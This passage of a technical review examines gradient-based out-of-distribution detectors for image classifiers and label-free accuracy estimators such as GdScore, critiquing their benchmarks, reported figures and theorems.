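On ImageNet, combining the feature norm with maximum softmax probability, energy or GradNorm's output factor improves detection on all four OOD collections. Igoe and colleagues connect this to overconfidence. Larger networks more often give confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so the output alone is less reliable and a second source of information helps more. The best combination in the table is the feature norm times the energy score (with its sign flipped so that higher means ID). It beats GradNorm on all four collections, although it is not derived from the gradient of a loss.

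ExGrad falls to 69.4% on ImageNet, the worst result in the table. Its conflicting factors are probably part of the reason, but they can't be all of it. Igoe and colleagues also tried flipping the output factor so that both factors should be high for familiar images. Multiplying the flipped factor by the feature norm still lowered the AUROC from 79.9% to 74.8%, and they say they don't know why.

They also varied the norm applied to the features, testing 12 norms with each of four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations paired energy with an exponent of 0.3 (the L1 norm uses 1) and reached 91.7%. They acknowledge choosing that exponent from results on the test data, so the figure is optimistic. A good combination of features and outputs does exist for this benchmark, but an engineer without the test data might not have picked it.

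The results for one of the gradient scores in the small-scale comparison look wrong. This score weights the labels by the model's own probabilities, as ExGrad does, but averages the gradients before taking the norm. The target is then $p$, so every gap $p_k - t_k$ is zero and the score should be 0 for any input. That would give an AUROC of 50%, but the reported figures are 72.5% for the whole network and 74.1% for the last layer. They must come from rounding errors or from code that computes something slightly different. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between GradNorm and its factors.

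### Do the deeper layers matter?

Lee and AlRegib argued that an unfamiliar image requires new features, so the network's earlier layers would have to change a lot. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis and object to it on theoretical grounds. A gradient at one input describes how to change the network's output at that input, without requiring its outputs at other inputs to stay the same. A crude adjustment that involves no new features could be enough to make that change.

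Their test, BatchGrad, tries to add the missing requirement. It takes one training image $x_i$ from each class $i$ and includes all of them in the quantity to differentiate:

$$S(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\Big\|\nabla\Big(\ln p_k(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln p_i(x_i)\Big)\Big\|_1$$

A change to the weights now has to suit the new image and the training images together, which should require real features. If the hypothesis is right, gradients from the whole network should detect OOD inputs better than gradients from the last layer. But averaged over the six pairs, BatchGrad reached 78.7% with the whole network and 92.5% with the last layer alone. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis doesn't explain why gradient scores work.

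The results for individual pairs make this much less convincing. The difference comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 classifier, on which the whole-network version scored 50.5% and 50.2%, no better than chance. On the other four pairs, the two versions average 92.9% and 92.8%. The whole-network version of plain ExGrad, which leaves out the training images, scored about 92% on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. So adding the training images seems to have broken the score on this network, perhaps because their gradients were so large that the test image's gradient barely affected the result.

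Another problem with the design is that the training images only add a vector that does not depend on the test image, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. That vector is close to zero if the network already fits those images well. This is consistent with the last-layer results, where BatchGrad and ExGrad differ by at most 1.1 points on any pair. The score does not measure whether a change that suits the test image would worsen predictions on the training images. Measuring that would take actual training steps.

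The ordinary comparisons are better evidence. Using gradients from the whole network instead of only the last layer changed ExGrad's average from 92.5% to 92.6% and GradNorm's from 90.6% to 89.2%. Huang and colleagues found a larger drop for GradNorm on ImageNet. The earlier layers therefore add little or nothing to simple gradient norms, though some other use of the same gradients might still help.

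### GAIA: gradients inside the network

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from attribution methods, which try to explain a prediction by marking the parts of an image that influenced it. These methods use the gradient of a class's output with respect to the activations inside the network, with the weights held fixed. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each pattern the layer detects. Chen and colleagues noticed that attribution gives sensible results on familiar images and messy ones on unfamiliar images, and they built two scores to measure this messiness.

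GAIA-Z scores an image by how many of its feature-map gradients are exactly zero. A gradient is zero where a position in a feature map has no effect on the predicted class, and familiar images have many such positions, far more than unfamiliar ones. The method computes the share of nonzero gradients in each feature map, squares the shares, adds them up over maps and layers, and takes the square root. A high score suggests that the input is OOD.

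GAIA-A averages the gradients over each feature map and combines two components. The output component is the gradient of $\sum_k \ln p_k$ with respect to the last feature map. That sum is $-C$ times the cross-entropy with a uniform target, so up to that factor the output component is the gradient of GradNorm's loss, taken with respect to activations instead of weights. The inner component measures how strongly earlier feature maps affect the last one. The output component tends to be larger for ID images and the inner component larger for OOD images, so GAIA-A divides the inner component by the square root of the output one.

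On CIFAR-10, with a 34-layer network, GAIA-Z had an average FPR95 of 3.26%, against 64.31% for GradNorm. The strongest competitor, ASH, which prunes and rescales the activations before scoring, had 26.36%. On CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had 29.10% and GradNorm had 86.32%. On ImageNet, GAIA-A did better than GAIA-Z. Its FPR95 of 37.42% was lower than GradNorm's 54.70% but higher than ASH's 32.18%.

The factorisation objection applies to only part of GAIA. GAIA-A's output component depends only on the softmax output and the last layer's weights, so a forward pass is enough to compute it. The inner component and GAIA-Z's zeros depend on every layer between the chosen feature map and the output, and they don't reduce to a product of two simple factors. They also carry useful information. On ImageNet, the output component alone had an FPR95 of 67.02% and the inner component alone 56.72%, while the two combined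 did far better than either.

Chen and colleagues also compared parts of the network. On CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z's FPR95 fell from 49.97% with only the last block to 27.86% with the last two, so the earlier block added useful information. On ImageNet, however, the last block alone worked best. Earlier layers are useful on some networks, provided that the score doesn't just add up the sizes of their gradients.

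These results have not carried over well to other test conditions. In a later comparison on the OpenOOD benchmark, GAIA's AUROC for near-OOD images was 85.1% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points across training runs of the same network. On ImageNet it was 67.0%, lower than GradNorm's 73.0%. Chen and colleagues report that GAIA also does poorly on transformer networks, which process an image as a sequence of patches, because attribution methods for convolutional feature maps don't suit them.

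### Three methods that don't need backpropagation

GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit and FOLD all take derivatives so close to the output that a formula replaces the backward pass. They still differ from GradNorm, because they use more of the feature vector than its norm, or more of the classifier than its output.

*GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) represents each class by a prototype, the average feature vector of its training images, and adds one artificial prototype $q$ for unfamiliar inputs. To compute $q$, the method blends the early activations of training images in equal parts with the prototype of each image's second most likely class, passes the blends through the rest of the network, and averages the resulting feature vectors. A new image then gets softmax probabilities over the $C$ class prototypes and $q$, with higher probabilities for closer prototypes.

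The method asks how the loss would change if the artificial prototype moved, assuming that the image belongs to a known class. The gradient with respect to $q$ is

$$g = p_{\text{ood}}\,\frac{h - q}{\|h - q\|_2}$$

where $p_{\text{ood}}$ is the probability of the artificial option. The fraction is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the prototype to the image's features. The gradient's L2 norm is therefore just $p_{\text{ood}}$, a softmax probability, and its direction shows where the features lie as seen from $q$. GROOD compares this gradient with the gradients of all the training images and uses the distance to the nearest one as its score.

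The objection applies to GROOD in that GROOD requires no backpropagation. But its score can't be reduced to a feature norm and a confidence, because two images with the same norm and the same output can have feature vectors pointing in different directions. The direction helps somewhat, as the full score had an AUROC of 91.16% for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, against 89.35% for the gradient's L1 norm alone. The plain distance to an artificial prototype gave 79.9%. El Araby and colleagues take this to mean that gradients contain richer information than distances. It would be more accurate to say that the formula makes better use of the features, since it contains only distances and directions between feature vectors.

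They also tested how much the artificial prototype limits the method. When they built it from 100 images of the same OOD collection used for testing, the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose to 91.0%, from 78.9% for the practical version. An operator won't have such images, but the gap suggests that the current way of choosing $q$ is far from the best one.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* changes the features before scoring them. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each feature, zeroes the 5% of features with the largest gradients, estimates the new logits, and computes the energy score from those. The reasoning is that high confidence on an unfamiliar image often comes from a few accidental features. Removing them should lower the image's score sharply, while a familiar image has many other features to support its class.

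For convolutional networks, the method works on the input to the last linear layer, where the gradient of the predicted class's logit is $w_c$, the weights of that class. One could therefore store the largest 5% of weights for each class in advance instead of computing gradients. The paper's estimate of the new logits, which it presents as an approximation, is exact at this layer because the logits are linear in the features. For transformers, the method uses the output of the final encoder block, and the same holds unless a normalisation step comes between that output and the linear layer.

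This also undermines the paper's explanation, which starts from the observation that gradients point in consistent directions around familiar images but are disorganised around unfamiliar ones. At the last layer, two images that the model assigns to the same class have exactly the same gradient, however different they look. The method may well work, but if so, it works because of the features it removes, not because the images' gradients differ.

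The reported results are strong. With a 101-layer DenseNet, the FPR95 was 7.91% on CIFAR-10 and 23.15% on CIFAR-100, against 13.92% and 28.27% for the best competitor. On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 transformer, the FPR95 was 33.62% against 36.97%. The ImageNet tables for convolutional networks are somewhat suspect, because six of the competing methods have identical figures, to two decimal places, for two quite different networks. This is almost certainly a copying error in at least one table.

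**FOLD.** *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slopes change. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a measure of overall curvature. Park and colleagues first measured the trace over all of a network's weights and found it larger for OOD data. On ImageNet, it was about 26,800 for familiar images, 46,500 for near-OOD images and 61,300 for far-OOD images.

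Measuring this over a whole network is slow, so FOLD measures the curvature of $\ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, the negative of the energy score, with respect to the features only. With respect to the logits, the second derivatives on the diagonal are $p_k(1-p_k)$. Their sum is ExGrad's output factor. Going one step further back, to the features, brings in the weights of the last layer, and the trace becomes

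$$\sum_k p_k\,\|w_k - \bar w\|_2^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

The trace measures how spread out the weight vectors of the plausible classes are. If the model gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the trace is a quarter of the squared distance between their weight vectors. For two similar breeds of dog, the vectors are probably close together, so the score is low and the input counts as familiar. For a dog and a teapot, the score is higher. ExGrad's output factor is 0.5 for any even split between two classes, so it can't distinguish these cases. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the trace is a constant multiple of that factor.

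So the factorisation objection applies almost completely to FOLD. Its score is a function of a softmax output and a fixed set of weights, and Park and colleagues present as one of its main advantages that it takes little computation, about as much as an ordinary prediction. They compared the version based on logits with the version based on features, which tests what the weights contribute. On CIFAR-10 the weights gave no gain (92.52% AUROC without them and 92.46% with them). On ImageNet they raised AUROC from 84.10% to 85.74%.

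Before computing the softmax, FOLD also divides the feature vector by a power of its norm, $\|h\|^\alpha$, which reduces the effect of large features. The best exponent was near 1 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 for ImageNet. Park and colleagues suggest that feature size is mostly noise on simple datasets but carries information on complex ones, which would agree with the pattern that Igoe and colleagues found. However, Park and colleagues' results suggest another cause. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, dividing by the full norm reduced FOLD's AUROC from 87.81% to 62.23% but barely changed that of maximum softmax probability (87.41% before, 87.65% after). If the norm carried essential information, removing it should have hurt both scores. Dividing by the norm also shrinks the logits and makes the softmax output nearly uniform, and FOLD may be more sensitive to this than maximum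 softmax probability is.

Averaged over four training sets in OpenOOD, FOLD had an AUROC of 87.20% and an FPR95 of 42.42%, compared with 85.42% and 49.99% for the energy score. A nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance to the nearest training features, had 86.23% and 43.24%. When Park and colleagues chose the exponent automatically, using only ID data, FOLD's average AUROC fell to 86.24%, level with the nearest-neighbour method. FOLD's advantage over the best older detectors is therefore small and depends on choosing the exponent well.

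### Where GradNorm stands now

Some recent comparisons omit GradNorm, including the main tables of *Gradient Short-Circuit* and of Park and colleagues. El Araby and colleagues include it among the 19 methods they compare under the OpenOOD protocol. The next table gives GradNorm's rank among those 19 and the AUROC, in percent, of the newer gradient methods.

| Training set | OOD images | GradNorm's rank | GAIA | GROOD | Best of the other 16 methods |
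|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 19th | 85.1 | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 19th | 92.1 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 18th | 70.8 | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 19th | 86.2 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 18th | 75.1 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 18th | 88.1 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 14th | 67.0 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 10th | 90.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |

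GradNorm is last or second to last on three of the four training sets. Its best result is 10th place, for far-OOD images on the full ImageNet. All the networks in this table are convolutional. Chen and colleagues also found GradNorm weak on two other convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with average AUROCs of 71% and 64%. Its poor results on that dataset therefore aren't specific to OpenOOD's network.

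GROOD beats all 16 methods other than GradNorm and GAIA in three of the eight rows, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. El Araby and colleagues describe its result for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100 as the best among methods that need no retraining. GAIA's average in the same table is higher, though it varied by 5.1 points between runs. On these figures, gradient methods as a group are not clearly better than the others. They are competitive when they use the features well, as GROOD does, but GradNorm is not competitive.

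On transformers trained on ImageNet, GradNorm does worse than chance. El Araby and colleagues report these AUROCs, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 39.3 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| ASH | 53.2 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 74.1 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| GROOD | 76.5 | 90.8 | 76.1 | 88.9 |

On these networks, OOD images tend to get higher scores, the reverse of what GradNorm assumes. Flipping the sign would turn 35.5% into 64.5%, still far below the results of the other two methods that work here. ASH, which also relies on the size of activations, fails on the same networks. El Araby and colleagues suggest that such methods depend on properties of the features in convolutional networks.

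GradNorm has had some success on transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on transformers that had been pretrained and then fine-tuned on four smaller datasets. For each dataset and degree of shift, they identified a top group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. GradNorm was in one of these groups, for far-OOD images with TinyImageNet as the training set. When they first projected each image's features onto the main directions of variation in its predicted class, GradNorm improved in 25 of 32 comparisons and entered four top groups. The projection changes only the features that go into the gradient formula, not the formula itself, which supports the view of Igoe and colleagues that GradNorm's performance comes from the features and outputs.

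### When altered images count as familiar

All of these rankings come from the standard setting, in which the ID test images look like the training images. In the full-spectrum setting, a detector has to accept the blurred bus and still reject the horse. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that this is a significant challenge for all current approaches. Data augmentation (training the classifier on altered copies of its images) helped in both settings.

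GradNorm's formula gives little reason to expect an exception. Suppose that blur reduces the feature norm of a bus, a known class, from 10 to 6 and flattens the output to $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$. Its score is $6 \times 0.30 = 1.8$. A sharp photograph of a horse, an unknown class, might have a feature norm of 5 and the confident output $(0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, which gives $5 \times 1.32 = 6.6$. Any threshold that accepts the bus also accepts the horse. Neither factor provides information that could separate a degraded image of a known object from an image of an unknown one.

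The newer methods might do better. FOLD, for example, should be less likely to flag an image as out-of-distribution when blur makes the model uncertain only between similar classes, such as a car and a bus. But the main comparisons for GAIA, GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit and FOLD all use the standard setting, so they don't test this.

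## How can a gradient norm estimate accuracy without labels?

The camera's operator can't learn what share of the month's photographs the classifier gets right from a detector's decision to accept or reject the blurred bus. GdScore is designed to track that share, using the same last-layer gradient as GradNorm. Xie and colleagues reason that a classifier would need a large training step to fit a test set on which it does badly. They therefore average the gradient over the whole set and treat a large result as a sign of low accuracy.

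### GdScore step by step

A training step requires labels, and the test set has none, so much of the design deals with replacing them:

1. Run the classifier on every test image to get its feature vector and softmax output.
2. Label each image. If the confidence is above 0.5, use the predicted class. Otherwise, draw one of the $C$ classes at random.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each image, and average these gradients over all $m$ images.
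4. Reduce the average to a single number, using a norm with exponent 0.3.

Written out, with $i$ numbering the images, the score is

$$S = \Big(\sum_{k,j} |G_{kj}|^{0.3}\Big)^{1/0.3}, \qquad G_{kj} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_{ik} - t_{ik})\,h_{ij}$$

The formula contains only features, softmax outputs and labels, so GdScore, like GradNorm, requires no backward pass. Unlike GradNorm, GdScore does not split into a feature factor and an output factor, because it averages slopes from many images, and slopes with opposite signs partly cancel.

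Xie and colleagues give random labels to images with low-confidence predictions, because labelling every image with its predicted class would treat all the predictions as correct. When the label is the predicted class, the absolute gaps between output and target, before any averaging, add up to $2(1 - \text{confidence})$. When the label is random, they add up to $2(1 - 1/C)$ on average, whatever the output. In a ten-class problem, the gaps therefore total 0.98 for an image with a confidence of 0.51, but 1.8 on average for an image with a confidence of 0.49. To some extent, then, GdScore counts the images below a confidence threshold, as ATC does.

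The exponent of 0.3 makes the score sensitive to how many slopes are nonzero. The lists $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ both have an L1 norm of 4, but with an exponent of 0.3 the first still gives 4 and the second gives about 102. The score is not strictly a norm, because its value for the sum of two lists can exceed the sum of their separate values, which becomes a problem for the theory.

### Results by kind of shift

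Xie and colleagues tested the score on 11 benchmarks with three convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2) and compared it with eight other estimators. For each network, they computed all the scores on a series of shifted test sets and measured how closely each one followed the true error. The table gives R², averaged over the three networks, for nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of shift | GdScore | Average confidence | ATC | ProjNorm |
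|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruption | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| ImageNet | Corruption | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| Entity-13 | New subgroups | 0.966 | 0.817 | 0.847 | 0.949 |
| Entity-30 | New subgroups | 0.959 | 0.781 | 0.823 | 0.949 |
| Living-17 | New subgroups | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| Office-31 | Natural | 0.608 | 0.493 | 0.593 | 0.162 |
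| Office-Home | Natural | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.135 |
| Camelyon17 | Natural | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.737 |

The corruption benchmarks repeat the same photographs with up to 19 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Any score that responds to damage will therefore follow accuracy to some extent. On ImageNet, average confidence already has an R² of 0.981, and GdScore's is only 0.005 higher.

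In the three benchmarks with new subgroups, the test images come from subgroups of the known classes that were missing from training. Xie and colleagues built these test sets from corrupted ImageNet photographs, so accuracy on them also varies with the type and severity of corruption. The high R² values may therefore reflect corruption more than new subgroups.

The remaining three benchmarks have natural shifts, but each has few test sets. Office-31 has photographs of office objects from three sources. Training on one source and testing on the other two gives six test sets across three separately trained networks. Office-Home has four sources, which gives twelve. The paper's Spearman correlations are consistent with these counts. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals, the correlations suggest only three test sets. With three points, an R² of 0.998 is weak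 evidence, and seven of the nine methods ranked all three correctly.

In Xie and colleagues' own results, other scores beat GdScore on some of the 11 benchmarks, although the paper describes it as the new state of the art on all of them. ATC did better on Living-17. The dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space, was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 (0.972) and Office-31 (0.622). In an appendix, the nuclear norm, a score based on the softmax outputs, beat GdScore on both Entity benchmarks with all three networks.

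Small differences in R² shouldn't count for much. For ResNet18 on corrupted CIFAR-10, the paper reports an R² for GdScore of 0.971 in the main comparison and 0.986 in a comparison of layers. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between methods. The results still support the conclusion that GdScore follows accuracy closely under corruption and usually does better than confidence-based scores on the few natural shifts tested.

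### Labels, threshold, layers and steps

On the corruption and subgroup benchmarks, GdScore worked about as well with uniform targets, predicted labels for all images or random labels for all images as it did with the true labels. Random labels contain no information about whether a prediction is correct, so in these tests GdScore must reflect changes in the features and outputs. On natural shifts, the alternatives did far worse than the true labels, and the mixture of predicted and random labels was the best substitute on average.

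The mixture depends on the confidence threshold, which Xie and colleagues varied for ResNet18. These are the R² values:

| Threshold | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| Office-31 | 0.495 | 0.532 | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.114 | 0.131 |

On CIFAR-10 the threshold hardly matters. A threshold of 0 keeps every predicted label, and using random labels as well raises R² by only 0.009. On Office-31, R² falls from 0.685 at a threshold of 0.4 to 0.114 at 0.8. Part of this drop may be chance, since there are only six test sets. But it occurs on the kind of shift where the labels matter, and an operator without true labels can't check which threshold works.

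Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 because a prediction with a lower probability is more likely to be wrong than right. This holds only if confidence matches accuracy. They measured the average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error. For CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.034, even on strongly brightened images. For a network trained on one source of Office-31, it was 0.22 on the second source and 0.44 on the third. With a gap of 0.44, the operator can infer very little from a confidence of 0.5 about the chance that a prediction is right.

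The choice of layer matters less than it does for GradNorm. On corrupted CIFAR-10, R² was 0.986 for the last layer of ResNet18 and 0.983 for all layers together. Only the block nearest the input was clearly worse, at 0.880. On a vision transformer, R² was 0.948 for the last layer and 0.953 for a middle block.

Xie and colleagues trained the network for up to 20 passes over the pseudo-labelled test set and found that the gradient from the first pass predicted accuracy best. They suggest that with more passes, the network gradually forgets its original training. They also found that R² fell as the exponent in the norm grew, and that any exponent below 1 gave satisfactory results. Similarly, L1 beat L2 in GradNorm's results.

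### What the theorems prove

Xie and colleagues introduce their theory with a regression that has a single weight. The model predicts $y$ by multiplying the input by $c$. The right multiplier was $\theta_s$ for the training data and is $\theta_t$ for the test data. If the labels for the test inputs come from the old relation, the gradient is

$$(c - \theta_s)\,\sigma = \big((c - \theta_t) + (\theta_t - \theta_s)\big)\,\sigma$$

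where $\sigma$ is the variance of the test inputs. Xie and colleagues interpret the first difference on the right as the model's distance from the best test model, and the second as the size of the shift. However, $\theta_t$ cancels out of the sum. The gradient does not depend on the new relation at all, and a model that fits its training data perfectly has a gradient of zero however much the relation has changed. The example describes a concept shift, which no method can detect from unlabelled inputs alone.

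The first theorem concerns $L_T$, the average loss on the test set with its true labels. For any two versions $a$ and $b$ of the last layer's weights,

$$|L_T(a) - L_T(b)| \le \max\big(\|\nabla L_T(a)\|_r,\ \|\nabla L_T(b)\|_r\big)\;\|a - b\|_s$$

Here $\nabla L_T$ is the gradient, and the exponents $r$ and $s$ are at least 1 and satisfy $1/r + 1/s = 1$. The inequality is correct, but it bounds only the difference in loss between two classifiers. If $b$ is the classifier after one training step from $a$, the theorem limits how much that step can change the loss, but not how high the loss was before the step.

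The gradient can be zero at very different accuracies, even when it is computed with true labels. Suppose the roadside photographs are so blurred that their features carry no information about the class. Cars, buses and bicycles are equally common, and the classifier gives each a probability of 1/3. Averaged over the test set, the output then matches the target for every class, so the gradient is zero, yet the accuracy is only 33%. The gradient is also zero for a classifier that labels every photograph correctly with full certainty.

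The second theorem puts an upper limit on the gradient itself:

$$\|\nabla L_T\|_r \le \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - p_y)\,\|h\|_r\big]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test data. As printed, this is false. The proof counts the gap for the true class and leaves out the gaps for all the others. For the roadside photograph with $h = (2, 1)$ and the true label "car", the gradient's L1 norm is 2.01, but the formula allows at most 1.00. Multiplying the right-hand side by $2^{1/r}$ repairs it.

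The repaired theorem supports part of the intuition. The gradient computed with true labels can be large only if the classifier gives many images a low probability for their true class, or if the features are large. But poor accuracy does not always produce a large gradient. Under thick blur, accuracy is poor and the gradient is small.

Neither theorem applies directly to GdScore, which replaces the true labels with pseudo-labels and uses an exponent below 1. For exponents below 1, Xie and colleagues offer a separate inequality, which limits the size of a training step by the change in the norm of the weights:

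$$\eta\,\|\nabla L_T(a)\|_r \le \big|\,\|b\|_r - \|a\|_r\,\big|$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This can't be right in general. If a step reverses the sign of every weight, the norm of the weights stays the same and the right-hand side is zero, although the gradient is not. The proof derives two inequalities that can hold together only when the gradient is zero.

So the theory gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall linearly as GdScore rises. The evidence for the score comes from the experiments.

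### Gradients and curvature of the entropy

*Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations* (Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) avoids pseudo-labels by replacing the cross-entropy with the entropy of the softmax output, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. This entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when the prediction is uniform.

Khramtsova and colleagues start from ProjNorm, which trains the network on the test set and measures how far its weights move. The first training step moves the weights by the step size times the gradient. Later steps depend on how the gradient has changed, which can be approximated using the Hessian (the table of second derivatives). The total distance is therefore at most the sum of two terms, one with the norm of the gradient and one with the norms of both the gradient and the Hessian. They compute these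 two norms once, for the last layer at its original weights, and skip the training.

They then convert the norms into an accuracy with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx w_0 + w_1 \times \text{Hessian norm} + w_2 \times \text{gradient norm}$$

To fit the three coefficients, they make many shifted test sets from labelled validation images, as Deng and Zheng did, and use the labels to compute the true accuracy on each set. For everyday photographs, they apply three random alterations per set, such as changes to contrast, brightness or colour. For handwritten digits, they paste the digits onto patches of photographs. The scale of the norms depends on the number of images, so they split a new test set into subsets of the same size as the artificial sets, estimate the accuracy on each subset and average the estimates.

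The entropy has an awkward property as a measure of uncertainty. Apart from the sign, its slopes with respect to the logits are those of the reversed divergence that GradNorm avoids, so they vanish both for a uniform output and for a fully certain one. With two classes, the absolute slopes add up to the following values:

| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
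| Sum of absolute slopes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

If blur lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.83, the sum increases fivefold. If blur lowers it further, to 0.60, the sum drops to 0.19, which is less than the sum at a confidence of 0.95. So the gradient norm doesn't rise steadily with uncertainty, and a very badly degraded test set could have a gradient norm similar to that of a fairly easy one.

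The Hessian may compensate for this. With two classes, the second derivative of the entropy with respect to the difference between the logits is −0.25 for a uniform output and 0 for a fully confident one, so it can distinguish the two extremes. The results tables give errors only for the two norms together, so they don't show how much the Hessian contributes.

Khramtsova and colleagues tested the method on 20 test sets. The digit classifier was trained on MNIST, and its test sets included house numbers and postal digits. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are newly collected versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. The WILDS test sets contain satellite images, tissue slides and wildlife photographs, while PACS and DomainNet mix photographs with paintings and sketches. The next table gives the MAE in percentage points. It includes confidence optimal transport (COT), which measures the optimal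 transport distance between the softmax outputs on the test set and the labels of the original data.

| Test sets | Gradient and Hessian | Average confidence | COT | Fréchet distance | ProjNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4.71 | 9.20 | 7.78 | 14.04 | 18.56 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.76 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 5.74 | 6.87 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.85 | 2.61 | 1.32 | 8.90 | 26.66 |
| WILDS | 3.16 | 7.98 | 5.93 | 4.99 | 11.75 |
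| PACS | 2.93 | 6.68 | 11.28 | 15.22 | 18.03 |
| DomainNet | 6.77 | 10.10 | 15.70 | 17.84 | 10.66 |

The gradient method has the lowest error in every row. Counting low-entropy predictions gave the only better result on any benchmark, an MAE of 2.16 points on PACS. With the same entropy threshold, that count was off by 32.71 points on digits, so it isn't a serious alternative.

An average can hide large relative errors. On the QuickDraw sketches in DomainNet, the classifier's true accuracy was 12.6%, and the gradient method's estimate was off by 9.1 points. An operator could still tell from that estimate that the classifier was nearly useless, but couldn't use estimates with errors that large to choose between two poor classifiers.

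The method was also 17 to 49 times faster than ProjNorm, depending on the dataset. For 1,000 images on one graphics processor, it took 2.1 to 4.8 seconds, while ProjNorm took 47.5 to 235.7 seconds.

### From a correlation to an accuracy

Xie and colleagues evaluate GdScore only by R² and Spearman correlation. These metrics don't show whether a line fitted to artificially altered images would also predict accuracy under a natural shift, as an operator would need it to.

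Khramtsova and colleagues found that such a line often fails. The dispersion score and ProjNorm followed accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images more closely than the Fréchet distance did, but both were less effective on CIFAR-10.1, a natural shift, where ProjNorm's estimate was off by 26.66 points from the true accuracy of 88.65%. Xie and colleagues reported an R² of 0.944 for ProjNorm on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the same network design, ResNet50. Training details differed between the two papers, but a method can have a high R² and still make large errors when estimating accuracy.

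Suppose the operator of the roadside camera digitally blurs labelled photographs and finds that percentage accuracy is 100 minus 10 times the score. After a month of real grime, the score is 3, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. If grime affects the features differently from artificial blur, the true accuracy might be 55%, and the operator could not detect the error from the fit.

Even a method that outputs a percentage directly, such as ATC, can have this problem. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of networks that classify scientific papers published in later years than the training data. For one network, the ATC estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true accuracies but were off by 19.76 points on average. Their R² against the line where estimate equals truth was −17.42, and any negative value is worse than guessing the mean accuracy every time.

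Their own method, ALSA, learns from labelled validation data which regions of logit space tend to contain correct predictions. Averaged over four networks, its estimates correlated less well with accuracy than average confidence did (0.85 against 0.91), but their mean absolute error was lower (1.30 points against 9.06).

The regression of Khramtsova and colleagues remained accurate on their natural test sets, which is stronger evidence for a gradient method than any of GdScore's R² values. They point out that their alterations mostly change the appearance of images and leave the correct labels unchanged, so the regression was not fitted to concept shift. Its coefficients are also specific to one network and one set of alterations, so another network needs a new fit.

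### Accuracy estimators in 2025 and 2026

Khramtsova and colleagues did not compare their method with GdScore, and the larger comparisons of 2025 and 2026 include neither method. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most did well on synthetic corruptions and generally failed on natural shifts. None of the ten uses gradients, but the result is relevant to GdScore because eight of its 11 benchmarks consist of corrupted images.

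Softmax outputs may be enough for a score that only needs to correlate with accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that use only a classifier's outputs. The best was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of softmax outputs for the whole test set. It is high when individual predictions are confident and together cover many classes. A classifier that confidently calls every blurred photograph a car would have a high average confidence but a low nuclear norm. The nuclear norm's R² averaged 0.984 across the networks compared. It became less reliable when some classes were much more common than others, because even an accurate classifier would mostly predict "car" on a test set made up mostly of cars.

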